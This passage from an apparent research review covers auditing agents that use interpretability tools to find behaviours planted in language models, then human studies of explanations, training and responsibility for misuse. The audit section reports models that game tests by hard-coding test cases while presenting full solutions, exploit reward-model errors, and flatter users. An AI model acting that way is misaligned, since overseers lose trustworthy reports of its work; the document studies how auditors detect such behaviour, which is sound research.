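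| Tools available to the agent | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three extra sampling tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, operated by scaffolding | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations that another testing program had held | 30.9% |

The sampling tools, which offer other ways of getting text out of the model, made almost no difference when the agent had to operate them itself. They helped more with scaffolding, where a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs, and the software ran the tool on all of them and gave the agent the results. This suggests that the tools were useful but the agent was bad at using them. However, scaffolding also gave the agent more evidence to read, and the limit on its work did not count what the tools returned, so some of the gain may come from that.

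The other five tools were interpretability tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity. Their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had made the audited model. On one group of models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on a second group and lowered average success on the remaining two by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools of all kinds did worse than chat alone. A researcher who had tested only the first group would have recommended tools that lower success on other models.

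### Why useful evidence did not lead to the answer

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a less resource-intensive test that checked whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on such tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Agents often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the sampling tools, the agent never used it. With scaffolding, this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but agents operating it themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When agents did use a tool, they often chose inputs that revealed little more than ordinary chat would have.

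Noisy tools also drew agents away from methods that worked. Agents that read the conversation summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The summaries did help with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, agents noticed that a model deferred to users even when the users were wrong. But they noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. One of the interpretability tools did even worse, with a success rate of 22.3%. It altered the model's internal activity, and agents investigated faults that the altered model often confessed to but did not have.

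In other cases, the agents saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases and presenting it as a full solution. An SAE picked out a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook the growing enthusiasm for an attempt to please the user.

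SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and SAEs gave little benefit overall. The chance of a jump this large arising by luck is just under 1 in 100 for any one model, so one such jump among 56 models would not be very surprising. But the agent's questions followed the SAE's clues, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes in 16 runs.

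### How closely an agent resembles a person

The three causes look much like the human failures in earlier studies. Leaving a tool unused is disuse, and following its false leads is misuse. Agents that stopped questioning the model after reading the summaries resemble the people who saw a screen full of coefficients and overlooked an apartment's odd combination of rooms. Some agents, like the data scientist who accepted the income spike, saw the decisive clue but misinterpreted it.

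These failures may have different causes in agents and in people. People often abandon a tool after too many false alarms, but the agent began every audit with no memory of earlier ones. It also had no colleague asking for a chart and no boss to satisfy. A person may give up on a tool that takes too many clicks, whereas an agent can read fifty summaries in moments. A fix that works for one may therefore fail for the other.

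Like people, agents can justify a wrong decision convincingly. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases that a classifier had already judged. It reversed the classifier's decision in eight of them, correcting two errors and introducing six new ones, often with a coherent written justification. The agent was wrong in 21 cases in all, and the system's rules sent only two of those to a human reviewer.

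*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can stand in for people. Seven models were given the tasks from a published study of explanations, in which people judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The best two models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did best on what participants would predict and worst on how confident participants would feel. The models may have seen the original study in their training data, which would make them look more human than they are.

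More recent tests are less encouraging. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had language models simulate the users in an experiment where people read the beginning of an AI's answer and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on 90.1% of confidently worded answers about college mathematics but only 6.2% of hesitant ones about philosophy. One simulated user looked up every answer, while another relied on at least 66% of every kind. Even the most accurate one was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It misjudged the differences in reliance between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by an average of 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only small and medium-sized open models, so the strongest models may do better.

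The choice of simulated user can also change a result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an AI customer-service agent helped simulated shoppers change or return their orders. Its success rate was 67.0% with one language model playing the shopper and 75.9% with another. On tasks where the simulated shoppers had always failed, real shoppers from the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulation, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated attempts each, and all five can fail by chance. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American English (an average error of 20.3 points) than for speakers of standard American English (11.7 points).

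These results matter most for studies of appropriate reliance, which depend on when a person believes a machine. A simulated user that accepts nearly everything cannot show whether an explanation makes people too trusting. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to compare concept-based explanations, presents the models as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) gives language models an even smaller role, checking whether participants will understand a study's questions as intended. A mistake in that check does little harm because people still provide the answers.

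### Whether stronger agents close the gap

Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might remember to use its tools, ignore false leads and think of better hypotheses. It might also find more behaviours through chat alone, so tools would add less.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit a model that had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such errors. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they showed features for single habits like this one but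 not the idea that connected them. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in plain text, often named that idea and raised the agent's success rate.

However, a stronger agent could still be distracted. Some agents could search all of the model's training data, while others could search only the data from the earliest stage, which contained the decisive documents. The agents with less data did better, apparently because those with all of it assumed the problem came from later training and searched there. For the agents with only the early data, searching was so effective that the plain-text tool was "almost a distraction".

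Researchers deliberately planted the behaviours in all these audits, which may make the tools look more effective than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small test models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They made the models in several ways and matched how strongly each version of a quirk showed in the models' answers. Even so, the tools' success varied greatly with the method used to make the models, and was often lower for the most realistic method.

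Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of implanting it. One model, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the researchers' software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled it.

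The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test for agents. An agent reads the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the change shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it shifted it by at most 15. Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

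None of the tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open challenge to get clear gains for agents from such tools.

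The tools' output changed the agents' answers, about as often for the worse as for the better, so disuse doesn't explain this result. The part of the prompt in question and the behaviour usually both appeared in the output, but almost never with a statement that one caused the other. When a change to the prompt did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. The agents had to guess what effect a change would have, as a loan applicant does when given a SHAP chart.

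This also helps explain why the tools look better on implanted behaviours. An implanted idea may show up in a model's internal activity when nothing in the conversation prompts it, and an agent can learn to look for this. When a behaviour arises naturally from a conversation, its cause is usually already in the conversation, so the agent learns nothing new from a tool that detects that cause.

Defenders of the tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that in four published cases where the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In one, a model ignored a faulty calculator because it had already computed the answer itself. Four cases are too few to establish whether the tool helps suggest hypotheses, and a cause is easier to guess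 once someone has noticed the behaviour and described it clearly.

The test is also artificial, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can change the prompt can run the model again and see the result, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Auditors most need these tools for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The tools' failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for those harder questions, but the two kinds may depend on different information inside the model.

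## Experiments that change the tool or train the user

In AuditBench, software that operated a tool for the agent helped more than the tool alone. Researchers have tried similar remedies with people, by redesigning the tool or training its users. Redesigned tools have made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, especially when the new display made errors easy to see. Training has produced small gains in accuracy, and one tutorial made some people worse at deciding when to rely on an AI system.

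### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, interface features that interrupt quick, automatic judgements. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten, so a random guess would find the ingredient to replace 10% of the time and the best swap about 1%.

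A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in a picture and recommended swaps, showing the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. In a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. Anyone who compared the picture with the list could notice that, say, the bread was missing from the list, so the experiment concerns users who overlook a visible problem.

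Some participants worked without AI, and some saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. The rest were each given one of three forcing functions, which required them to click a button to see the advice, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers recruited 260 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the results of 199. They excluded the others mainly for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate.

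| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With forcing functions, people chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 48% of the time, compared with 64% without them. They still caught far fewer of its errors than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because people also used good advice less. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people found the main source of carbohydrates about 67% of the time with forcing functions and 72% without. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so a simple delay may work about as well as asking people to decide first.

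Participants found the system more complex with forcing functions (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without them). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but these two differences could be due to chance. More generally, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and liked least, so a company that picks its interface by user ratings may pick one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

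Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The researchers worry that such designs mostly help people who already do well. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at finding the main source of carbohydrates. Only the first group clearly trusted and liked the system less with forcing functions.

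Everyone who received advice also received an explanation. The experiment therefore can't show whether forcing functions made people study the explanation or just gave them time to work out the answer themselves. Testing the same delays with unexplained advice would separate the two.

### Making a wrong answer easy to see

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept bad advice partly because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 online participants.

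The task was to find the real exit from a maze with four possible exits. The AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a line from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line instead of solving the maze.

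In the first experiment, 340 people saw the recommendation with or without the line. On small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced this over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. People could easily find the exit of a small maze themselves, so that task needed no explanation.

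Another 170 people received the path in words, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the line, but this group accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation. This is good evidence that poor design can make an explanation useless even when it contains the answer.

The researchers then tried to make errors on the large mazes impossible to miss. In one version, the line stopped when it reached a wall. In another, it turned blue after crossing one, and nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw it, and each faced about three wrong recommendations, so the true rate of over-reliance may not be zero. The effect is still large for such a small change, and it resembles the result of the apartment-price experiment, in which a note about an odd apartment helped people correct the model. But both designs require software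 that can identify what users should look at. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the path itself, and in most real tasks no program can detect the AI's errors so reliably.

A fourth experiment changed the reward instead of the display. Each of 114 people solved half of the large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and half for a bonus of 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, and the line again reduced over-reliance. Flat payments, like the one in Kaur and colleagues' experiment, may therefore explain some of the carelessness in other experiments. People at work may also have little reason to check an AI's advice if their employer rewards only speed.

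The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between a fixed 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. This fits the idea that people value explanations that save effort, although 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

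A line through a maze practically proves whether the answer is right, which most explanations of machine-learning models, such as SHAP charts, do not. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge both this difference and the fact that their explanations were always accurate. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for explanations that make an answer easy to check, such as marking a defect so an inspector can look at it, than for feature attributions.

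They also use their theory to interpret Bansal and colleagues' results, suggesting that explanations did not help with reviews because people could judge the reviews easily, and did not help with law school questions because the arguments were hard to follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known. A fair test would make the arguments easier to check and measure whether people then caught more errors.

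### Redesigned tools for inspecting models

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool based on research into how people explain things to each other. When explaining a diagnosis, people tend to say why it is more likely than another, and they give a few reasons at a time. Many interpretability tools instead show a score for every feature at once. They also often fail to separate the evidence in a case from how common the outcome is, which people are known to neglect.

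The new tool keeps the two apart with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For an outcome h, an alternative h′ and evidence e,

log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The first term on the right shows how likely the two outcomes were before anyone saw the evidence. The second is the weight of evidence, which is positive if the evidence favours h. Suppose one patient in ten has flu, and fever is twice as common in patients with flu as in those without. A fever then raises the odds of flu from 1:9 to 2:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 18%. A chart that showed only strong evidence for flu might hide that the patient probably doesn't have it. When there are many possible outcomes, the tool rules them out in stages, for example by first explaining why a disease is viral and not bacterial.

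This redesign changes both the information the method provides and how it is displayed. In interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used the tool on a practical task, most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the probabilities of the outcomes before any evidence, which the tool was designed to make clear. Participants often used all of its displays and asked to switch between them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial. The study had no comparison tool, so it does not show whether weight of evidence works better than SHAP.

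*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, a tool that lets people rewrite an explanation as well as read it. CoExplain approximates a neural network with a decision tree, a set of branching if-then rules. Users can change the rules, and the software converts the edited tree back into a network. It can also improve a user's rules by adjusting thresholds, such as a minimum floor area, or by reorganising the branches. The researchers expected people to understand rules better if they helped to write them.

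A study of 43 people compared CoExplain with read-only explanations and with rules that people could edit only by hand. Both kinds of editing improved people's understanding of the model and brought the model closer to their own views. CoExplain took less time and fewer edits than editing by hand.

When people can change the model, an improvement in their understanding is hard to interpret. In a preliminary study, 14 students wrote rules and then predicted the output of a model trained with those rules. People should find it easier to predict a model that follows their own reasoning, even if they never understood the original model. The study also tested only whether students could simulate the model, not how they made decisions with it.

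Agreement between the user and the model isn't always an improvement. Most of the 14 students preferred rules that made sense to them, although the researchers' rules were more accurate. A doctor could use such a tool to correct a model's mistake, or to remove a surprising pattern that is true. The firm that disliked LIME's unexpected explanations faced a similar risk.

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers find bad explanations among thousands written by AI models that answer questions about pictures. The tool automatically scores each explanation in three ways, for instance by checking whether its claims match the picture. Users can select a range for each score, see related examples on a map, and open any example to see how the tool calculated its scores.

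The researchers compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet-style display that showed the same kinds of information but had no interactive filters. Sixteen people, mostly PhD students, used each tool for ten minutes and pointed out any explanations or scores that looked wrong.

| | ExCritique | Spreadsheet-style display |
|---|---|---|
| Examples inspected | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| Examples flagged as a possible problem | 2.44 | 1.69 |
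| Usability, out of 100 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Mental and other workload, out of 100 | 27.0 | 27.8 |

Only the difference in flagged examples was statistically significant, and barely so, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47. Because the information was comparable, the gain probably came from how people could search it. One participant needed two clicks to find examples high on one score and low on another, but had to scroll for them in the other display.

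Nobody checked whether the flagged examples really had problems, so the count measures people's opinions. A tool that merely made people more suspicious could also raise it. But some of their suspicions were clearly justified. One explanation got the relationship between a cow and a sheep wrong and still received full marks on one score because it mentioned both animals.

The interactive dashboards that Kaur and colleagues tested did not help practitioners. The difference from ExCritique may be due to the task, since Kaur's participants answered five set questions about a model, whereas ExCritique's users had to search a large collection, a task filters are designed for.

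### Teaching people what the model has learned

Some users can read an explanation but do not know enough about the subject to understand it. In the hotel-review task that Lai and Tan used, the word "Chicago" suggests a fake review, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Readers cannot learn this from seeing the word highlighted. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) therefore taught people the model's patterns before asking them to judge reviews.

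They tested two kinds of tutorial, alone and in combination. One was a list of guidelines from research papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room's layout. The other gave participants ten reviews to judge and, after each one, showed them the correct answer and the words that mattered most to the model. The first experiment had 480 Mechanical Turk workers, 80 of whom received no training.

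After a tutorial, people judged about 60% of new reviews correctly without help from the AI, compared with 86% for the model. Every trained group did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for people given guidelines or randomly chosen examples. People did no better with examples that an algorithm had selected to cover the model's most important words, or to repeat them at intervals, than with random ones. About 90% of people who received both guidelines and examples found the tutorial useful, more than in most other groups, but they were no more accurate.

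In the second experiment, another 480 people all took a tutorial, and most then had help while judging reviews. Highlighting important words in a single colour made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the software used green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for those associated with fake ones. Adding the model's prediction, or a statement of its accuracy, did not clearly improve results further. The colours may have already revealed the prediction, since the model probably considers a review full of red words fake.

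The third experiment tested training separately from the highlights. Training improved people's accuracy with all three kinds of highlight that Lai and colleagues tried. People also did better with highlights from a simple model than from a neural network, although the neural network was more accurate (91% compared with 86%). An organisation that chooses the most accurate model may therefore give its staff explanations that are harder to use.

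These experiments measured accuracy and opinion but not appropriate reliance. They are some of the clearest evidence that training helps, but the benefit is limited. Untrained participants in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment did about as well when they saw only the model's prediction and its accuracy. Training may still be worthwhile if people need to make their own judgements instead of copying the model's.

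Interviews with 16 engineering students, who thought aloud as they judged reviews, suggest why the tutorials did not achieve more. Seven of the 12 who had seen examples relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching, and all 12 were confused about why the words mattered. One could find no "rhyme or reason" for them. The users had paid attention, but the explanations did not include the reasons behind the model's patterns, so the failure lies partly in the explanation method.

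### Correcting people's view of themselves and of AI

People also need to know how their own ability compares with the AI's. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages, with advice from an AI. Some took a tutorial and some did not, and some people in each group saw explanations of the advice. People who overrated their own performance relied on the AI too little.

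The tutorial gave people the correct answers after they had made their first decisions. If they had chosen wrongly, it explained why the right answer was right and why theirs was wrong. The tutorial made people much better at judging their own performance, but on average it did not significantly improve their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

The average combines two opposite effects. After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and became less accurate. He et al. suggest that the people who had underrated themselves learned they were better than they had thought and then wrongly felt superior to the AI. For example, someone who expected to get 50% right may learn that they got 65%. If the AI gets 75% right, they may do worse by rejecting more of its advice.

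A tutorial like this should therefore tell people how accurate the AI is as well as how accurate they are. The tutorial addresses a mistaken belief that users bring to the task, which better explanations would not necessarily correct. The explanations in this experiment, based on the logical units of the text, did not improve people's self-assessment or their reliance on the AI.

Other lessons deal with the weaknesses of AI systems. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied whether teaching people about machine learning changes how they use it. Summarising this line of work, He and colleagues report that a brief lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on cases unlike those the model had learned from. They also report that tutorials in general helped only some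 people, and only in an appropriate form. The lesson on performance differences gives people a specific reason to doubt certain predictions, which is more useful than a general warning to be careful.

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) investigated whether people who already know more about AI benefit more from explanations. They showed 410 personnel managers in Germany a recreation of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants. Each manager saw it first without explanations and then with one of three types of explanation: a list of important features, a what-if example, or the general criteria behind the ranking. The managers rated each version and answered five factual questions about it with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

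Explanations slightly improved the managers' opinion of the dashboard, mainly among those with medium or high AI literacy. Their understanding was a different matter. These are the average numbers of correct answers out of five for managers who saw the list of important features:

| AI literacy | Without explanation | With important features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 |
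| High | 1.98 | 3.35 |

Only the improvement in the high-literacy group was statistically significant. But that group's initial score was unusually low, barely above the 1.67 expected from random guessing. Managers with equally high literacy in the study's other groups scored higher than this group when neither had explanations, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. What-if examples made managers with low literacy less accurate, lowering their average from 2.93 to 2.36.

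Managers in this study rated their own AI literacy, and those who rated it highly tended to understand the dashboards less well. Some were probably overconfident. The study included no training, so it cannot show that a course would help. It measured managers' opinions and how well they read the display, not whether they chose better applicants. Still, the results give employers a reason to test what staff understand instead of asking them.

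### Feedback on whether a decision was right

People may also learn when to trust an AI by finding out after each case whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions.

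In the re-analysis, a positive score means that people working with AI did better than either the person or the AI alone.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

People who received feedback did better mainly when they also had explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany reliable advice. Without it, they cannot learn that a convincing explanation often comes with a wrong answer. If this is right, many experiments have tested explanations without giving people the feedback they need to learn to use them.

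The evidence is still limited, since only 24 results come from experiments with both feedback and explanations, and the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The researchers checked the characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the result stayed the same. They agree, however, that only new experiments can show cause and effect.

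Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment received feedback after every case. They did well with the AI's help, but no better with explanations than without them. A good result in a study that provides both feedback and explanations therefore does not mean that the explanations contributed to it.

Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had recorded every decision. Over time, people learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, but only when the cases contained useful clues about when to follow it. They warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. Many jobs provide only that kind of feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

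## Who should answer for misuse, the designer or the user

Experiments have not settled who should answer for misuse, because redesign and training have each helped some people with some tasks. Some people blame the tool's design, while others blame the user's lack of training, the explanation method or the workplace. More than one of these may be at fault, but who is expected to fix the problem depends on which one is blamed.

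### The case against the designer

The argument for holding designers responsible has three steps:

- Many competent users make the same error with a tool.
- People who differ in skill and experience are unlikely to share an error because of personal failings, so the tool probably invites it.
- A designer can remove the cause once for everyone, whereas every user would have to learn to avoid it.

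This argument comes from aviation. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a U.S. Air Force report by the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, analyzed 270 accounts of pilots misreading instruments or signals. Pilots anonymously described their own errors or ones they had watched. The most common specific error, with 36 accounts, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots had to combine readings from more than one pointer on the altimeter. In another 47 accounts, pilots read an instrument the wrong way round, so their response made the problem worse. Fitts and Jones found these errors among pilots at all levels of experience, and concluded that better instruments should make it possible to eliminate most of them.

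Fitts and Jones also studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), engineers were customarily held responsible for equipment failures, and the people who selected and trained pilots were held responsible for pilots' mistakes. Fitts and Jones argued that many accidents result directly from the design of equipment and its position in the cockpit. A newspaper report, *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, describes a post-war Air Force study in which half the reported errors involved using the wrong control, such as lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear. A pilot who does this already knows what the flaps are for, so more training on them is unlikely to help.

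In their 1947 study, Fitts and Jones counted errors but not correct readings, so they could not show that experience made no difference to how often pilots erred. They predicted that redesign would work but had not tested this, and they said much research had to come first. They also asked the officials in charge of pilot training to review their findings.

Some of the pilot errors that Fitts and Jones studied have close parallels in interpretability tools. In 25 accounts, a pilot trusted a faulty instrument, and Fitts and Jones wanted instruments to show when they had failed. A LIME display could similarly warn users when its weighted sum fits the model badly. But the data scientist who accepted the income spike at age 38 had read the chart correctly, so a clearer chart would not have helped. The software would have had to prompt them to question the data. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot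 Error* (1989) found that the pair's categories for control errors applied better to cars and computers than their categories for instrument-reading errors did. Chart designers can therefore borrow the general argument more safely than the list of errors.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) applied the argument to explainable AI, claiming that researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. A researcher who knows how SHAP divides credit may find its charts clear and not notice how other people will read them. Similarly, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues write that most feature attribution methods start from a mathematical definition of importance, and that their developers check only later, if at all, whether the results are useful to people.

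A defender of the tools can dispute the first step of the argument, because the participants in the misuse studies were competent at machine learning but not necessarily at using the tools. They had short tutorials, which they may not have absorbed. In Kaur's 2020 survey, hardly anyone could explain what the charts measured. Mistakes people make before learning to use a tool are weak evidence that its design is bad.

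Critics of the designer can answer that people at work may get even less instruction. Anyone can download SHAP for free without reading its documentation, so a tool that is safe only after careful study will often be misused. This argument is strong for free software but weaker for a tool that a hospital or bank gives only to selected staff.

### The case for training

Supporters of training can compare interpretability tools to statistical software. A statistics program calculates a p-value for anyone, but people need instruction to understand it, and no screen layout can fully replace that instruction. They likewise need instruction to understand a SHAP value, which has a precise meaning as a way of dividing credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. On this view, an organisation should expect misuse if it gives expert tools to untrained people, and it should either train them or withhold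 the tools.

General competence in machine learning may not be enough to use an interpretability tool well. Ten practitioners tried Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' weight-of-evidence tool, which presents evidence in log-odds ratios. On average, they rated the role of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 out of 7, but their familiarity with log-odds ratios at only 3.2. They took a tutorial of about 40 minutes with equations, examples and comprehension questions. Those who spent longer on it tended to answer more accurately afterwards, even if they had less experience of machine learning.

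This is weak evidence that the tutorial caused the better answers, because everyone took it and careful people may take longer over everything. Participants spent a third of their tutorial time on prior probabilities (how common each outcome is), but seven of the ten struggled with them, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. They still correctly answered questions for which prior probabilities were relevant, possibly because the tool displayed them and so made up for what the tutorial had failed to teach.

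Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that a tutorial should be an integral part of any interpretability tool. Their argument supports training users but makes it partly the designer's job, since a tool released without a tutorial would be unfinished. Employers would still have to give staff time to learn. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also want researchers who publish new methods to state where those methods are unsuitable.

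The main difficulty for this position is that experience and tutorials have had weak or mixed effects in experiments. Kaur and colleagues explain this with bounded rationality, the theory that people make decisions with limited information and limited ability to process it. People therefore tend to satisfice, or settle for what seems good enough, and training will not give them unlimited attention. This leads Kaur and colleagues to ask how to design tools for people who will never attend to everything on the screen.

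Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and a user has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 seems plausible because cheaper cabins were on lower decks, and raising the age to 70 seems plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive. A user in the habit of choosing plausible answers could be right or wrong here. Lowering the fare reverses the prediction, but raising the age does not, because the passenger was travelling first class.

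Supporters of training can use this example too. If people always take shortcuts, a course could teach them better ones, such as entering the new age and running the model again. Kaur found that experience gave little protection, but training might still help, because using machine learning for years is different from being taught to avoid a particular mistake.

### The case against the explanation method

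If an explanation is wrong, a better display or a better-trained user can't help. Rudin (2019) opposes using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because, as Kaur and colleagues summarise the argument, these explanations may not faithfully represent the model's behaviour. Rudin recommends glassbox models instead, since users can read the model itself.

Suppose a short list of rules reproduces a black-box credit model's decisions for 950 of 1,000 applicants. For the other 50, the rules and the model disagree, which a loan officer can notice by comparing their decisions. For the 950, the rules may reach the model's decision for reasons the model did not use, and the officer can't easily notice this. A clearer display would make the mistaken reasons more convincing. If the rules matched the model completely, the bank could use them and discard the black box.

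SHAP has a different problem, which is that people cannot reliably use it to answer what-if questions about flexible models. In both cases, the person who chose the model can do more to fix the problem than the chart's designer or reader. Choosing a glassbox model may reduce performance only slightly, if at all, as with the GAM that matched a black box on income data.

But practitioners also misread glassbox charts. In Kaur's 2024 experiment, people with GAM charts did about as badly as people with SHAP charts. The data scientist who accepted the age spike was also looking at a faithful chart.

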